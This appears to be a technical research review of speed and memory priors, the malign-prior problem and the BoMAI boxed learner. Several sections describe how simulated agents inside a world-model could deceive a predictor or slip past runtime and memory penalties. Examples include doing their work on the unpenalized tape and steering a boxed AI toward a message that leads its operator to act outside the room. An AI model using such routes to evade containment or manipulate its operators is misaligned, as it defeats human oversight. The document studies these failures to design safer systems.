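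The value of c determines how many episodes ahead a program can usefully precompute. Suppose each episode needs ℓ steps and a program has access in advance to the learner's actions. Precomputing d episodes adds as much to the penalty as c × d × ℓ ordinary steps and removes ℓ, because the penalty depends on the limit per episode and not on the number of episodes. Precomputation therefore lowers the penalty only while d is less than 1/c, which is 20 episodes with Cohen's value. A program without advance access to the actions has to cover every possible sequence of them. With two possible actions and ten time steps per episode, there are 1,024 sequences in the first episode alone, so precomputing even that episode doesn't lower the penalty. Christiano added that precomputation is harder still because the program would also have to cover the random variation in the observations. Cohen welcomed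 this but did not want a defense that would fail in a deterministic world.

In May 2019 Cohen changed the prior again. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) measures a world-model's complexity by the number of states in its Turing machine, the internal conditions that determine what it does next. Storing a table in the machine takes states, so a model with a huge built-in table counts as complex even if a short program could generate the table. Cohen had earlier rejected a similar measure because a universal machine needs few states, and one that runs its random input as a program reproduces a mixture of all hypotheses, including malign ones. Choosing the single most probable model would then no longer keep the malign hypotheses from combining.

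The May version's safety theorem concerned models whose reward depends on events outside the learner's sealed room. It assumed that such a model does some computation that an equally accurate benign model can skip. According to an appendix, the designer chooses β by guessing how many extra steps the bad model needs and how many states it might save, then making β small enough that the penalty for the extra steps outweighs the advantage of having fewer states. Cohen and colleagues guessed that the extra steps would amount to one fortieth of the computation needed between episodes, after allowing for the bad model to put 90% of its apparently wasted work to use.

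The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a bad model that might save computation instead. It predicts accurately for the actions a human would take and for one further action that it steers the learner toward. For all other actions, it outputs zero reward without computing what would happen. Cohen replied that the penalty counts only computation for the actions the learner actually takes, so skipping the others saves nothing. And if the model selects that further action for its effects outside the room, it has to compute those effects, which a benign model need not do. This answer depends on the assumption about extra computation, which the theorem does not prove. The version published in 2020 dropped the runtime penalty and penalized memory instead.

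### Fast approximations found by agents

Even if the prior penalizes every step of computation, the agents can look for a shortcut instead of simulating our universe in full. Dai raised this possibility when discussing quantum mechanics, which ordinary computers are thought to need exponential time to simulate exactly. A strong enough penalty would keep an exact simulation from being the most probable model for a very long time. Dai suggested that, in the meantime, the best predictor might be an artificial intelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer, finds clever ways to approximate a human mind, and eventually uses its predictions to manipulate the person reading them.

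Cohen replied that the agents are unnecessary. If they use some algorithm A to predict, the prior also contains A by itself. A program that simulates the agents, then runs A, and at some point deceives the user must be slower than A alone.

Dai answered that it may also be much shorter. A good approximation of human behavior could take many bits to write down, while a program for an agent that has a reason to discover that approximation could be short. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to travel, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

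Christiano made the same point in terms of bits. Specifying the laws of physics takes n bits, and writing out a fast approximation of them takes a much larger number, N. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits, while one that contains a scientist needs about n, because the scientist then derives the approximation by reasoning.

Suppose this saves a million bits. Under S_Kt, the scientist's program could be up to 2^1,000,000 times slower before the runtime penalty cancelled the saving. With Cohen's β = 0.9 and c = 1/20, the same saving offsets only about 130 million construction steps, which a machine that performs a billion steps per second completes in about an eighth of a second. In general, if the reasoning takes R steps and saves b bits, the penalty outweighs the saving only when it exceeds b/R bits per step. Nobody knows b or R for a real case, but for a million bits and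 10^18 steps (roughly 30 years of work for the same machine), the threshold is 10^(−12) bits per step.

Cohen's main objection was that whatever method the agents use probably has a short description of its own. They would need to make guesses about an unknown world with limited computation, which is what a speed prior does. They might adjust the prior because only some worlds contain predictors worth influencing, but a program could make the same adjustment directly. That program would then predict as well as the agents without simulating them or planning to deceive anyone.

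Dai and Christiano thought the agents could do better than a speed prior. A speed prior puts short programs first, but scientists who know the laws of physics can judge an approximation by how well it should reproduce those laws. They would try good approximations early, even long ones. Cohen called the comparison unfair because he thought an ordering based on reasoning was only a prior updated on evidence. Christiano replied that finding the laws takes evidence, but that reasoning can then rank the approximations before anyone tests them against data.

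Cohen also suggested a program that contains the laws of physics and searches for the best approximation that runs within a set time. It would be almost as short as the laws themselves. Christiano noted that a search through all programs would be far too slow to have appreciable weight under a speed prior. A faster search needs good methods, and he asked for a method that no agent could match in both length and speed. Cohen expected such methods to exist, since many useful algorithms are simple to state, but he had no specific example.

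An agent inside a simulation may also run its algorithms more slowly than a machine built for them. Cohen was 97% confident that the slowdown would be at least a factor of two. Doubling the runtime adds a penalty of one bit under S_Kt, but 1.4 trillion bits for a computation of 10^15 steps with β = 0.999. Christiano answered that, on some universal machines, a program could let the agents write new code that runs at full speed. A small bug in the code that simulates their physics might be enough to allow this.

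In Cohen's design, though, each world-model is a machine with fixed rules, which its inhabitants can't rewrite. Dai and Christiano suggested that the machine could have the most heavily used part of the prediction algorithm built in, and Christiano thought that building in a single inner loop would recover nearly all the lost speed. Cohen replied that each built-in part makes the machine longer. With enough of them, the machine is just the prediction algorithm plus an instruction to deceive, which is longer than the prediction algorithm alone. They disagree about the cases in between, where an agent has one or two fast built-in routines and works out the rest, and no one has shown by calculation which programs do best in those cases.

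Xu reports a related argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast way to solve a classification problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for an especially fast network could take more time than that network would save. The fastest program overall may therefore contain a network that does unnecessary computation, some of which could be malign optimization.

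### Predicting a richer universe from a poorer one

The agents' computation counts toward the program's running time, so a program that takes T steps cannot contain agents who perform more than T steps of reasoning. If the penalty keeps T small, the agents live in a world with little computing power and have to predict one with much more. Dai noted that making this prediction could require research equivalent to our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

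A runtime penalty counts strongly against civilizations that have to evolve first, but less against an agent written directly into the program, because that agent can start work at once. Christiano thought that the computation needed to simulate agents probably ruled out elaborate alien civilizations but not simpler scientists. If prediction takes a lot of research, the agents need more time, but a program that contains the results of the research and no agents is also longer.

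The agents only have to do better than the other programs that the penalty leaves in contention. Those are approximations too, so the agents don't have to match an exact simulation of our universe from the start. The review beneath Xu's essay argues that a reasoner can even be influenced by other universes without simulating them in detail. It might estimate what typical simulators want and conclude that it is probably in one of their simulations. A runtime penalty has little effect on a hypothesis that roughly estimates what a universe's inhabitants want instead of simulating the universe.

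Under Cohen's prior, the more accurate model eventually becomes the most probable. It gains on its rivals with each observation, while the penalty applies to the limit per episode and does not grow with the number of episodes. Suppose an exact honest model starts 1.4 trillion bits behind the agents' approximation and gains 0.01 bits per observation. It catches up after 140 trillion observations. Until then, the approximation can remain the most probable model, and the agents may deceive the user. Each exposed deception reduces their weight, but Christiano pointed out that the theorem allows any finite number of deceptions.

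### Which simulators each penalty excludes

A stronger penalty removes more kinds of simulator, but an extreme one also removes the programs that make useful predictions. *Musings on the Speed Prior* observes that a sufficiently strong preference for speed leaves only a lookup table that memorizes everything. Such a table has no basis for predicting new cases, so the prior also needs a substantial preference for short programs, and that preference gives simulated agents a chance to influence predictions. In Cohen's design, where world-models have access to random bits, the most probable model when β is very small just copies those bits to its output, which is harmless but useless.

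| Penalty | Simulators it excludes | Simulators that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| S_Kt | Those that save fewer bits than the logarithm of their slowdown | Slow universes with short enough descriptions |
| S_Fast | Those that save fewer than half that many bits | More slow universes than under S_Kt |
| Penalty per step, with free construction | Almost none before BB(10^12) episodes, in Christiano's example | Any universe whose agents' forecasts fit in a precomputed table |
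| Penalty per step, including construction | Universes that run for many steps before agents evolve | Agents written directly into the program, if their reasoning is cheap enough |
| Penalty so strong that length hardly matters | All that depend on lengthy reasoning | Lookup tables and random guesses, which contain no agents |

Dai asked whether any value of β leaves the learner safe and still able to answer hard questions. Raising β makes the learner more capable by allowing more computation, but beyond some point a malign agent may become the most probable model. Cohen advised starting with a very small β and increasing it gradually. Dai replied that this works only if the designer knows how wide the safe range is, since too large a step could overshoot it. Cohen then suggested fixing β at a safe value, excluding models that use fewer than s steps per episode, and slowly raising s until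 the learner performs as well as a human. This assumes that a malign model always takes longer than the corresponding benign one by at least some constant factor, which is the point in dispute.

The formulas establish how many bits each penalty subtracts, and Christiano's argument shows that free construction makes the draft's penalty ineffective for any practical length of time. It is still a matter of judgment how short a program with agents can be, how quickly the agents can find an approximation, and whether a program without agents can find one with as little computation. Christiano thought the only good arguments for a runtime penalty apply when hypotheses are weighted by running time alone, regardless of length. He expected the required penalty to depend on the laws of physics and to be larger for a universe that is harder to compute.

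## What a runtime penalty costs when the true process is slow to compute

A runtime penalty lowers the weight of slow honest hypotheses as well as slow malign ones. The loss of accuracy depends on t(n), the number of steps the true program needs to print the first n symbols. If t(n) is a polynomial, the penalty is a few dozen or a few hundred bits. If t(n) grows exponentially, the guaranteed limit on error can become too loose to be useful. Our world may be in the second group, because nobody knows a fast general method for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer.

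### Regret as a function of running time

Regret is how much more error a predictor makes than one that knows the true process. On a deterministic sequence, the informed predictor makes no errors, so the regret of S_Kt equals its total error. For a true program of L bits, this is at most about 0.69 × (L + log₂ t(n)).

For a true program of 100 bits and a sequence of a million symbols, the Solomonoff limit is 69 however slow the program is, while the limit for S_Kt varies widely with the program's speed.

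| Steps to print n symbols | log₂ t(n) | Limit on S_Kt's total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 40 | 97 |
| n¹⁰ | 199 | 207 |
| 2^(√n) | 1,000 | 762 |
| 2^(n/10) | 100,000 | about 69,000 |
| 2^n | 1,000,000 | about 693,000 |

A predictor that always gives each bit a probability of one half has a total shortfall of 500,000, so the last limit guarantees nothing. At 2^(n/10), the guarantee still rules something out, but it allows an average shortfall of 0.07 per symbol forever.

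Filan and colleagues note that S_Kt converges to the true distribution if the factor by which it underrates that distribution grows more slowly than exponentially. A factor of 2^n is too large to be informative. A model of fair coin flips gives every n-bit string a probability of 2^(−n), so it never underrates any distribution by more than that factor, even though it predicts nothing.

S_Kt also falls back on coin flipping. A program that copies n stored bits to its output needs about n bits of storage and roughly n steps. If the true program is short and takes 2^n steps, its Kt value is about the same as the copying program's. If it takes 2^(2n) steps, the copying program's Kt value is lower by nearly n bits. A copied string can continue with a 0 or a 1 at the same Kt value, so the copying programs give no information about the next bit.

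### A sequence that the speed prior never learns

An empty guarantee does not prove that a predictor fails. However, the construction that Filan and colleagues used to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for S_Kt also yields a sequence on which prediction fails at every step.

The idea is easier to see with a cruder predictor. Suppose it predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 when there is a tie. Now let each bit be the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The sequence is 101010…, which a very short program can print, yet the predictor is wrong every time.

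Any program A that approximates the prior S_Kt to within a small relative error can be used to construct a sequence that its own predictions always get wrong. Given the first n−1 bits, A computes approximate weights for the two possible continuations. The next bit is set to 1 if the weight for 0 is at least as large as the weight for 1, and to 0 otherwise. A predictor that uses A to pick the likelier bit, and picks 0 when there is a tie, is therefore wrong at every step.

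In the 2016 proof, A runs in polynomial time, so these errors contradict the bound for S_Kt. But the known algorithm for A takes doubly exponential time, and so does computing the sequence built from it. Then log₂ t(n) grows exponentially, and the errors don't contradict the bound.

The exact S_Kt fails too, so the approximation does not cause the failure. If A is accurate to within 1%, S_Kt never assigns the true bit a probability above about 50.5%.

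The Solomonoff prior learns the sequence because a program that generates it needs only the code for A and an instruction to output the less likely bit. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the total shortfall is at most about 6,900. A predictor that picks the likelier bit can be wrong only when the shortfall is at least one half. It therefore makes fewer than 14,000 errors over all time, whereas the predictor based on A makes a million errors in the first million symbols.

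The same construction works against any computable predictor, and it fails against the Solomonoff prior only because that prior is uncomputable. The problem therefore comes from computability in general rather than from the runtime penalty in particular. The penalty does affect how slow to compute a sequence must be for the predictor to fail on it. S_Fast can be approximated in exponential time, so a sequence computable in exponential time is enough to make it fail. For S_Kt, the construction does not show what happens on such sequences.

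### Predictions about the physical world

This sequence by itself is little cause for concern, because we have no reason to expect nature to produce the opposite of what a predictor expects. The practical question is how many steps it takes to compute the world we observe. Schmidhuber reasoned in the other direction, assuming that a speed prior had generated our universe and drawing conclusions about physics from that.

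From his postulate about slow data, he inferred that the universe is unlikely to get many times older than it is now. The chance of it lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for a thousandfold increase in age. He also expected measurements on entangled particles, as well as radioactive decays, to follow a fast pseudorandom generator, and algorithms that rely on truly random input from the environment to scale badly.

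He conceded that the claim about randomness is hard to refute. Finding the generator would confirm the claim, but failing to find one by a given date would not disprove it.

His prediction that large-scale quantum computation will not work well is easier to test. He reasoned that such computation would require exponentially growing resources in interfering "parallel universes". In the lecture published by Serious Science, he applies the prediction to universal quantum computers that could break codes, but exempts some machines, including those that simulate quantum systems.

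By 2026 quantum computers had gone beyond what leading classical methods could simulate in practice. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on 70 error-protected qubits that took about 15 minutes. The accompanying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes a 64-qubit circuit with 314 T gates, the operations that make this kind of circuit hard to simulate. It reports a fidelity (closeness to the ideal state, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.349 with 95% confidence. The team reached this level by discarding runs in which it detected errors. In November, *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor.

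Code-breaking needs far larger machines than the one in the Chicago experiment, which used 76 physical qubits. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 3.14 days and about 23,000 cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit that resists one kind of error. The estimate assumes that this kind of error never occurs. If it occurs about once an hour in each qubit, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

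These results don't yet refute Schmidhuber. Tracking every component of a 64-qubit state takes about 2^64, or 10^19, operations per step. If computing the rest of the universe's history takes 10^120 steps, simulating the experiment adds almost nothing to the total. With this brute-force method, simulating a quantum computer would begin to take more computation than the rest of the history at around 400 reliable qubits. A machine that could factor 2,048-bit numbers would be larger than that, and building one would be much stronger evidence against him.

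### Why an honest simulation may be exponentially slow

An ordinary computer can describe the state of q qubits with 2^q complex numbers. That is about 10^15 for 50 qubits and 10^90 for 300. An honest hypothesis that simulates physics exactly may need at least that many steps.

For a system of q qubits, with q fixed, S_Kt imposes a one-time penalty of roughly q bits plus the logarithm of the number of time steps. The penalty for a 300-qubit system would be about 300 bits, which a predictor could overcome with a modest amount of data. A gram of matter contains more than 10^21 atoms, and if all of them had to be treated as one entangled system, the penalty would exceed 10^21 bits. A penalty on every step is harsher. With β = 0.999, it reaches about 1.6 trillion bits in a single pass over the amplitudes of 50 qubits.

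Much of the world may be easier to compute than this. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) places the difficulty in particular regimes, such as strongly correlated electrons in two or more dimensions. An honest hypothesis about everyday events could perhaps approximate everything else. But it would then have to compete with approximations found by simulated agents, which is the case Cohen, Dai and Christiano disagreed about.

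Better classical algorithms would also shrink the penalty. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that count the solutions of certain logical formulas with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Simulating a quantum circuit reduces to this counting problem. But *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the prospects for quantum advantage probably have not changed much and that the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical. The formula for a deep circuit can also have far more variables than the circuit has qubits, so the time may still be exponential in the number of qubits.

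Impracticality matters less for a prior, because a prior includes every program, whether or not anyone could run it. If the exponent in the running time were √n, for example, S_Kt's runtime penalty for a circuit whose formula has a million variables would be about 1,000 bits instead of a million.

A forum post, *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, starts from Schmidhuber's reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers solve efficiently, and BPP is the corresponding class for classical computers with access to random bits. Suppose the prior over universes penalizes classical running time. If classical computers cannot simulate quantum effects efficiently, this prior would give very little weight to a universe full of such effects. Finding ourselves in one would then be evidence that BQP equals BPP. Someone who finds it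 odd to learn a mathematical fact this way can instead reject the penalty or the classical machine that defines it.

### A quantum reference machine

The steps in S_Kt are steps of a classical universal machine. Switching to another classical machine usually slows programs by at most a polynomial factor, so log₂ t changes by at most a constant factor and an added constant. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* describes the extended Church–Turing thesis, the broader claim that a classical machine with random bits can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation. Quantum computers may be a counterexample.

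A quantum Turing machine gives each possible transition a complex amplitude instead of a probability. If simulating q qubits takes q³ steps on such a machine and 2^q steps on a classical one, the runtime penalty for a 1,000-qubit system is about 30 bits on the quantum machine and 1,000 bits on the classical one. Changing the machine shifts the odds by at most a constant factor under the Solomonoff prior, but under a speed prior the shift can keep growing with the size of the system.

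The change would remove the handicap that an honest simulation of quantum physics has against agents in a classical universe. Agents in a quantum universe would get the same benefit, so the odds between them and the honest hypothesis might hardly change. Some agents could also gain from quantum search, which finds one item among N in about √N tries. The penalty for searching 2^100 candidates would then be 50 bits smaller, though a program without agents could use the same method.

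The designer would in effect be writing a belief about physics into the prior. If a quantum computer turned out to be unable to simulate our physics efficiently, the true hypothesis would be slow again. The error bound for S_Kt would also need a new proof, because the existing proof is for classical machines.

The *Gentle Introduction* separately describes using a quantum computer to calculate the ordinary speed prior, with a quadratic speedup, or an exponential one if the approximation is cruder. Many of the probabilities are so small that the error can exceed the result unless the algorithm runs a great many trials. Calculating the prior faster would not change which hypotheses it favors.

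### A graded penalty or a fixed budget

A designer could set a time limit instead of penalizing each doubling of runtime. Vovk's 1989 method, which Filan and colleagues compare with S_Kt, allows a hypothesis to run for at most γ(n) steps and read at most α(n) bits of its program when computing the probability of a string of n symbols. Here γ is polynomial and α is logarithmic.

The limit on how much of its program a hypothesis can read keeps the number of candidates manageable. If the limit α(n) is 10 × log₂ n bits after n observations, there are only n¹⁰ possible beginnings of a program. The limit also excludes long stored tables, since a hypothesis can use only about 200 bits of its program after a million observations. But it restricts benign hypotheses too, and one that needs 1,000 bits could not use them all until there were 2¹⁰⁰ observations.

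Suppose the time budget γ(n) is n³ and the predictor has seen a million symbols.

| Hypothesis | Effect of S_Kt | Effect of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, n² steps | Loses 40 bits | Allowed |
| Honest, n⁴ steps | Loses 80 bits | Excluded |
| Simulated civilization, 10^60 steps before it predicts | Loses 199 bits | Excluded until n reaches 10^20 |

The budget excludes the civilization however short its program is, which S_Kt cannot do. But it also excludes an honest process that is only slightly too slow. The predictor cannot learn that process from any amount of data while it exceeds the limit, so realizability fails. S_Kt penalizes the same process by another 40 bits, and the predictor can still learn it.

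### When honest and malign hypotheses are both slow

Both approaches work best when the honest hypothesis is much faster than the simulators. Three invented hypotheses with fixed running times illustrate this. An exact honest simulation is 500 bits long and takes 2^1,000 steps. A program containing agents in a simpler universe is 600 bits long, takes 2^300 steps and predicts equally well until the agents choose to deceive. An approximation without agents is 2,000 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, but loses 0.01 bits per observation. The table gives the total penalty for each after n observations, and the hypothesis with the lowest total has the most weight.

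| Charge per doubling of running time | Honest simulation | Agents | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 600 | 2,000 + 0.01n |
| 1 bit, as in S_Kt | 1,500 | 900 | 2,040 + 0.01n |
| 10 bits | 10,500 | 3,600 | 2,400 + 0.01n |

Without a penalty, the honest simulation leads the agents by 100 bits. A penalty of a seventh of a bit per doubling of running time is enough to put the agents ahead, and under S_Kt they lead by 600 bits. At 10 bits per doubling, the approximation leads for the first 120,000 observations, after which the agents lead. The penalty would work as intended if the honest simulation and the agents swapped running times, and it would not change the odds between them if they were equally slow.

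A fixed runtime budget has the same problem. Any limit that excludes the agents here also excludes the honest simulation, so the approximation determines the predictions. A much tighter limit, or a much larger penalty, would also remove the approximation and leave programs that copy stored data or random bits.

In his exchange with Dai, Cohen suggested treating the best predictions possible within k steps as if they were the true probabilities. A learner restricted to such models might never consider an exact simulation of physics, but he thought it would be intelligent enough for practical purposes once k exceeded the computation done by a human brain. If he was wrong and the penalty was set at a safe level, he expected the learner to be useless rather than dangerous. Dai saw no way to find a level that was both safe and useful, because trial and error would be dangerous.

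## A memory penalty for a boxed reinforcement learner

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter replaced their reinforcement learner's runtime penalty with a memory penalty before publishing the design in 2020. The learner, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize reward only within the current episode. Cohen and colleagues prove, given an assumption about memory, that BoMAI probably ends up with no reason to influence the world outside the room. They intended the penalty to discourage models of that outside world. It has less effect on simulated universes, because the design allows unlimited computation between episodes without penalty.

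### The sealed room

BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives BoMAI zero reward for the remaining steps. The paper's appendix sketches a glass chamber surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with explosives that go off if the pressure in the vacuum rises.

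An ordinary reinforcement learner might seek power to control its own rewards. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the operator has already given all the rewards that BoMAI was trying to maximize, so gaining power outside would not increase them.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI either plans with its single most probable world-model or lets a human mentor choose the actions. The more information it expects to gain from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. Both proofs assume realizability, meaning that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

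### A dangerous model that fits all the data

The argument about the room shows that outside influence is useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI plans with a learned model, and the model may be wrong about this.

Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. One world-model predicts the reward that the operator gives, and another predicts the value that the cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, the two models have made identical predictions. Their predictions differ for a plan in which BoMAI persuades the operator to start some process after leaving the room, and the process later changes the cell. Under the second model, this plan could earn the maximum reward, so BoMAI has a reason to try it if that model is the most probable one. Past data cannot separate the two models, so the prior has to favor the first.

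### A machine with two phases

Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine that reads random bits and BoMAI's actions, and writes observations and rewards. The machine has two work tapes, one unlimited and one with only ℓ one-bit cells, and it alternates between two phases.

| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading BoMAI's actions | Allowed | Reading the next action starts the episode |
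| Writing observations and rewards | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Tape with ℓ cells | Available | Available |
| Unlimited tape | The head cannot move | Available |

The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, each cell halves the weight, a penalty of one bit. The weight also depends on which Turing machine the model uses, but the 2020 paper doesn't specify how.

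A model in which reward depends on the outside world has to compute what the operator will do after leaving the room before it can output the reward. It cannot do this between episodes, because the operator's behavior depends on actions that BoMAI has not yet taken. It therefore needs memory cells for the outside world as well as for the room. If the room takes a million cells and the relevant part of the outside world takes another 10,000, then with β = 1/2 the penalty lowers this model's prior by a factor of 2^10,000 relative to a model of the room alone.

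An accurate model of the true environment can avoid that penalty. Nothing outside affects the room during an episode, so the model can pause its simulation of the outside world and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. The room has finitely many possible states, so some finite ℓ is enough to model it. The true environment therefore keeps a positive weight, however large and complicated the outside world is.

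A machine can also store facts in its internal states, which the 2020 penalty does not count. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) defines the space of a model as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states. Doubling the number of states therefore increases the space by as much as adding one cell. The paper also specifies the rest of the prior, which divides weight among all machines with the same number of states, so each machine with many states gets much less weight.

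### From less memory to benign models

The safety proof begins with a lemma about memory. Let μ be a perfectly accurate model and ν̂ᵢ the most probable model at the start of episode i. Lemma 1 states that, as β goes to zero, the following probability goes to 1, whatever policy chooses the actions:

P(from some episode onward, Space(ν̂ᵢ) ≤ Space(μ)).

The proof combines all models that need more space than μ into one mixture. When μ generates the data, the probability that the mixture's likelihood reaches c times that of μ infinitely often is at most 1/c. If β is small enough, μ starts with more than c times the mixture's total weight. The probability that a model needing more space than μ is the most probable one infinitely often is then below 1/c.

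This can require a very small β. Suppose the true machine has 2^(−100) of the weight among models with the same number of cells. To get c = 1,000 from this proof, β has to be about 2^(−110), so each extra cell adds a penalty of 110 bits, more than the true machine's 100 bits of complexity. If the room takes a million cells, the true model's memory penalty is 110 million bits.

The second step needs a definition of a benign model. A model's reward output matches some feature of the real world if the two have the same probability distribution under every sequence of actions. The model is benign if that feature, in a given episode, does not depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. The reward the operator types in meets this condition, but the later contents of the memory cell do not.

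The Space Requirements Assumption is that, with probability 1, every non-benign model that is accurate enough uses more space than μ. A model is accurate enough only if its probabilities for all future events, under the policy BoMAI actually follows, differ from the true ones by at most some small ε.

The Eventual Benignity theorem is proved by contradiction. By a theorem of Hutter's, the most probable model eventually becomes and stays accurate to within ε. Suppose it were still non-benign infinitely often. Then, by the assumption, it would use more space than μ infinitely often, since it does so whenever it is accurate but non-benign. But Lemma 1 makes it likely that, from some episode onward, the most probable model never uses more space than μ. So the probability that the most probable model is benign from some episode onward goes to 1 as β goes to zero.

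### The test on game-playing agents

Cohen and colleagues tested whether modelling a larger environment takes more memory, which is a much simpler claim than their assumption. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked the neural-network agent with the least memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the agent's widest hidden layer, and the size of a task by the number of values that describe its state.

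Tasks with larger states generally used wider networks. The pendulum-balancing task, with 3 values in its state, used a network of width 8, and the two versions of the walking-robot task, with 24 values each, used widths of 400 and 1,600. The relation is loose, since the two robot versions differ in width despite having equally large states, and the smallest task, with 2 values, used a wider network than the pendulum task.

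These figures are weak evidence about BoMAI. The width of one layer is a rough measure of memory, and the programmers had no particular reason to make it as small as possible. Several of the networks learned which actions to take without learning to predict the environment. The assumption is also about how a model of the room compares with a model of the same room plus something outside it, and none of the ten tasks was chosen to contain another. The paper suggests testing such nested environments next, but reports finding no existing data, and it says "we certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

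### Simulators on the unlimited tape

The definition of the machine suggests how simulated agents who try to influence BoMAI might get around the penalty, though neither version of the paper discusses them. Between episodes, a short program could simulate a universe until intelligent agents evolved and worked out what they wanted BoMAI to do. They could then copy their conclusions into the ℓ cells before the next episode. Their universe would stay on the unlimited tape, which the penalty doesn't count. Cohen had closed a similar loophole in his earlier draft by penalizing precomputation. Here precomputation is unpenalized by design, because the true environment needs the same phase to update the outside world.

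The agents might copy Rohin Shah's bad model, which predicts zero reward for everything except human actions and one action that it steers the learner toward. Between episodes, they look for a message that would earn BoMAI a high reward and also lead the operator to do something useful to them after leaving, and they use that message as the one action. BoMAI sends it and the operator gives the predicted reward, so the observations never contradict the model. Cohen had answered Shah that such a model would be penalized for computing the outside effects, but under BoMAI's final prior it can do much of that computation without penalty.

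The message still takes up memory. A thousand characters at eight bits each need 8,000 cells, which add a penalty of 880,000 bits at the β calculated above. A model with the same description of the room and no message would avoid this penalty. The agents would therefore have to save cells elsewhere, perhaps by finding a more compact description of the room than any program without agents could.

Cohen, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano disagreed about a similar question under the runtime penalty. Christiano objected that an exhaustive search without agents would be too slow, but here slowness between episodes isn't penalized, which strengthens Cohen's position. A benign program could search all the descriptions that fit in ℓ cells, leaving the agents little chance of finding a better one.

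The agents might instead alter the description of the room without making it larger, for instance by changing how the simulated operator reacts to certain messages. If the altered description fits in the same number of cells, the memory penalty does not change the odds between the honest and malign models. Those odds then depend on the rest of the prior. In the 2021 version, that part favors machines with few states, and a machine that simulates a simple universe may have few states.

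Cohen and colleagues come closest to an answer with the Space Requirements Assumption, which covers every accurate non-benign model. In the 2021 version, they add that the reward output of a non-benign model "may not model anything recognizable at all". That description could cover rewards that simulated agents invent. But they justify the assumption by arguing that modelling outside events takes extra space, and this argument is weaker if the agents did the modelling between episodes.

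The agents' model might even count as benign. Its reward is whatever the operator gives if the message is on a list the agents chose, and zero otherwise. Once the list is fixed, the reward depends only on what happens in the room, so the model is benign under a literal reading of the definition, even though the agents chose the list for its effects outside the room. On that reading, the theorem would not exclude the model even if the assumption were true.

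### The most probable model and the mixture

Because BoMAI plans with one model instead of a mixture, many improbable malign models cannot combine to mislead it. If the honest model has 40% of the posterior and a thousand malign models share the other 60%, a mixture can be mostly malign while BoMAI plans with the honest model. But if one malign model has 11% and nine honest variants have slightly under 10% each, BoMAI plans entirely with the malign one.

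Using one model also makes learning much slower in the worst case. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) compares using the most probable model with taking a weighted majority vote, given a list of deterministic models in order of decreasing weight. The most probable model is the first on the list that still fits the data. A wrong prediction may eliminate only that model, so if the true model is number m, there can be m − 1 errors. With a weighted majority vote, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so there are at most about 2 log₂ m errors if the weights fall as 1/i². For the millionth model, the limit is about 40 errors instead of nearly a million.

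For noisy data, Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* bounds the total expected squared error in terms of w, the true model's prior weight. The bound is ln(1/w) for the mixture and about 1/w for predictions based on the most probable model. In general, the larger bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A stronger memory penalty lowers w, which raises both bounds. If w is 2^(−110,000,000), as the earlier figures suggest, the bound is about 76 million for the mixture and about 2^110,000,000 for the most probable model.

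Even these bounds cover only predictions a limited distance ahead. The safety theorem requires accuracy about the whole future, and no bound in terms of prior weight is possible for that. Hutter's example is a model that predicts ones forever when the true sequence is n ones followed by zeros. The wrong model can rank above the true one until the first zero appears, and n can be any number. Eventual Benignity therefore guarantees that, with high probability for small β, a safe episode will come, but it does not limit how long that takes.

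The delay comes from the accuracy requirement, not the memory penalty. By Ville's inequality, the likelihood ratio in Lemma 1 is unlikely ever to reach c, so a small enough β probably excludes, from the first episode on, models that need more space than μ. But the Space Requirements Assumption applies only to very accurate models, so a crude model that uses little memory can lead early on, and it may be malign.

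Cohen and colleagues offer an informal reason to expect safety earlier. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly, especially from episodes that the mentor controls, that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a reasonable answer to the model that predicts the memory cell, but a weaker one to simulated agents, who can correctly predict that opening the door ends the rewards and still steer BoMAI toward a particular message before the door opens. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and a harmful plan in an early episode could violate that assumption.

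## Can the smallest circuit for a task contain a deceptive optimizer?

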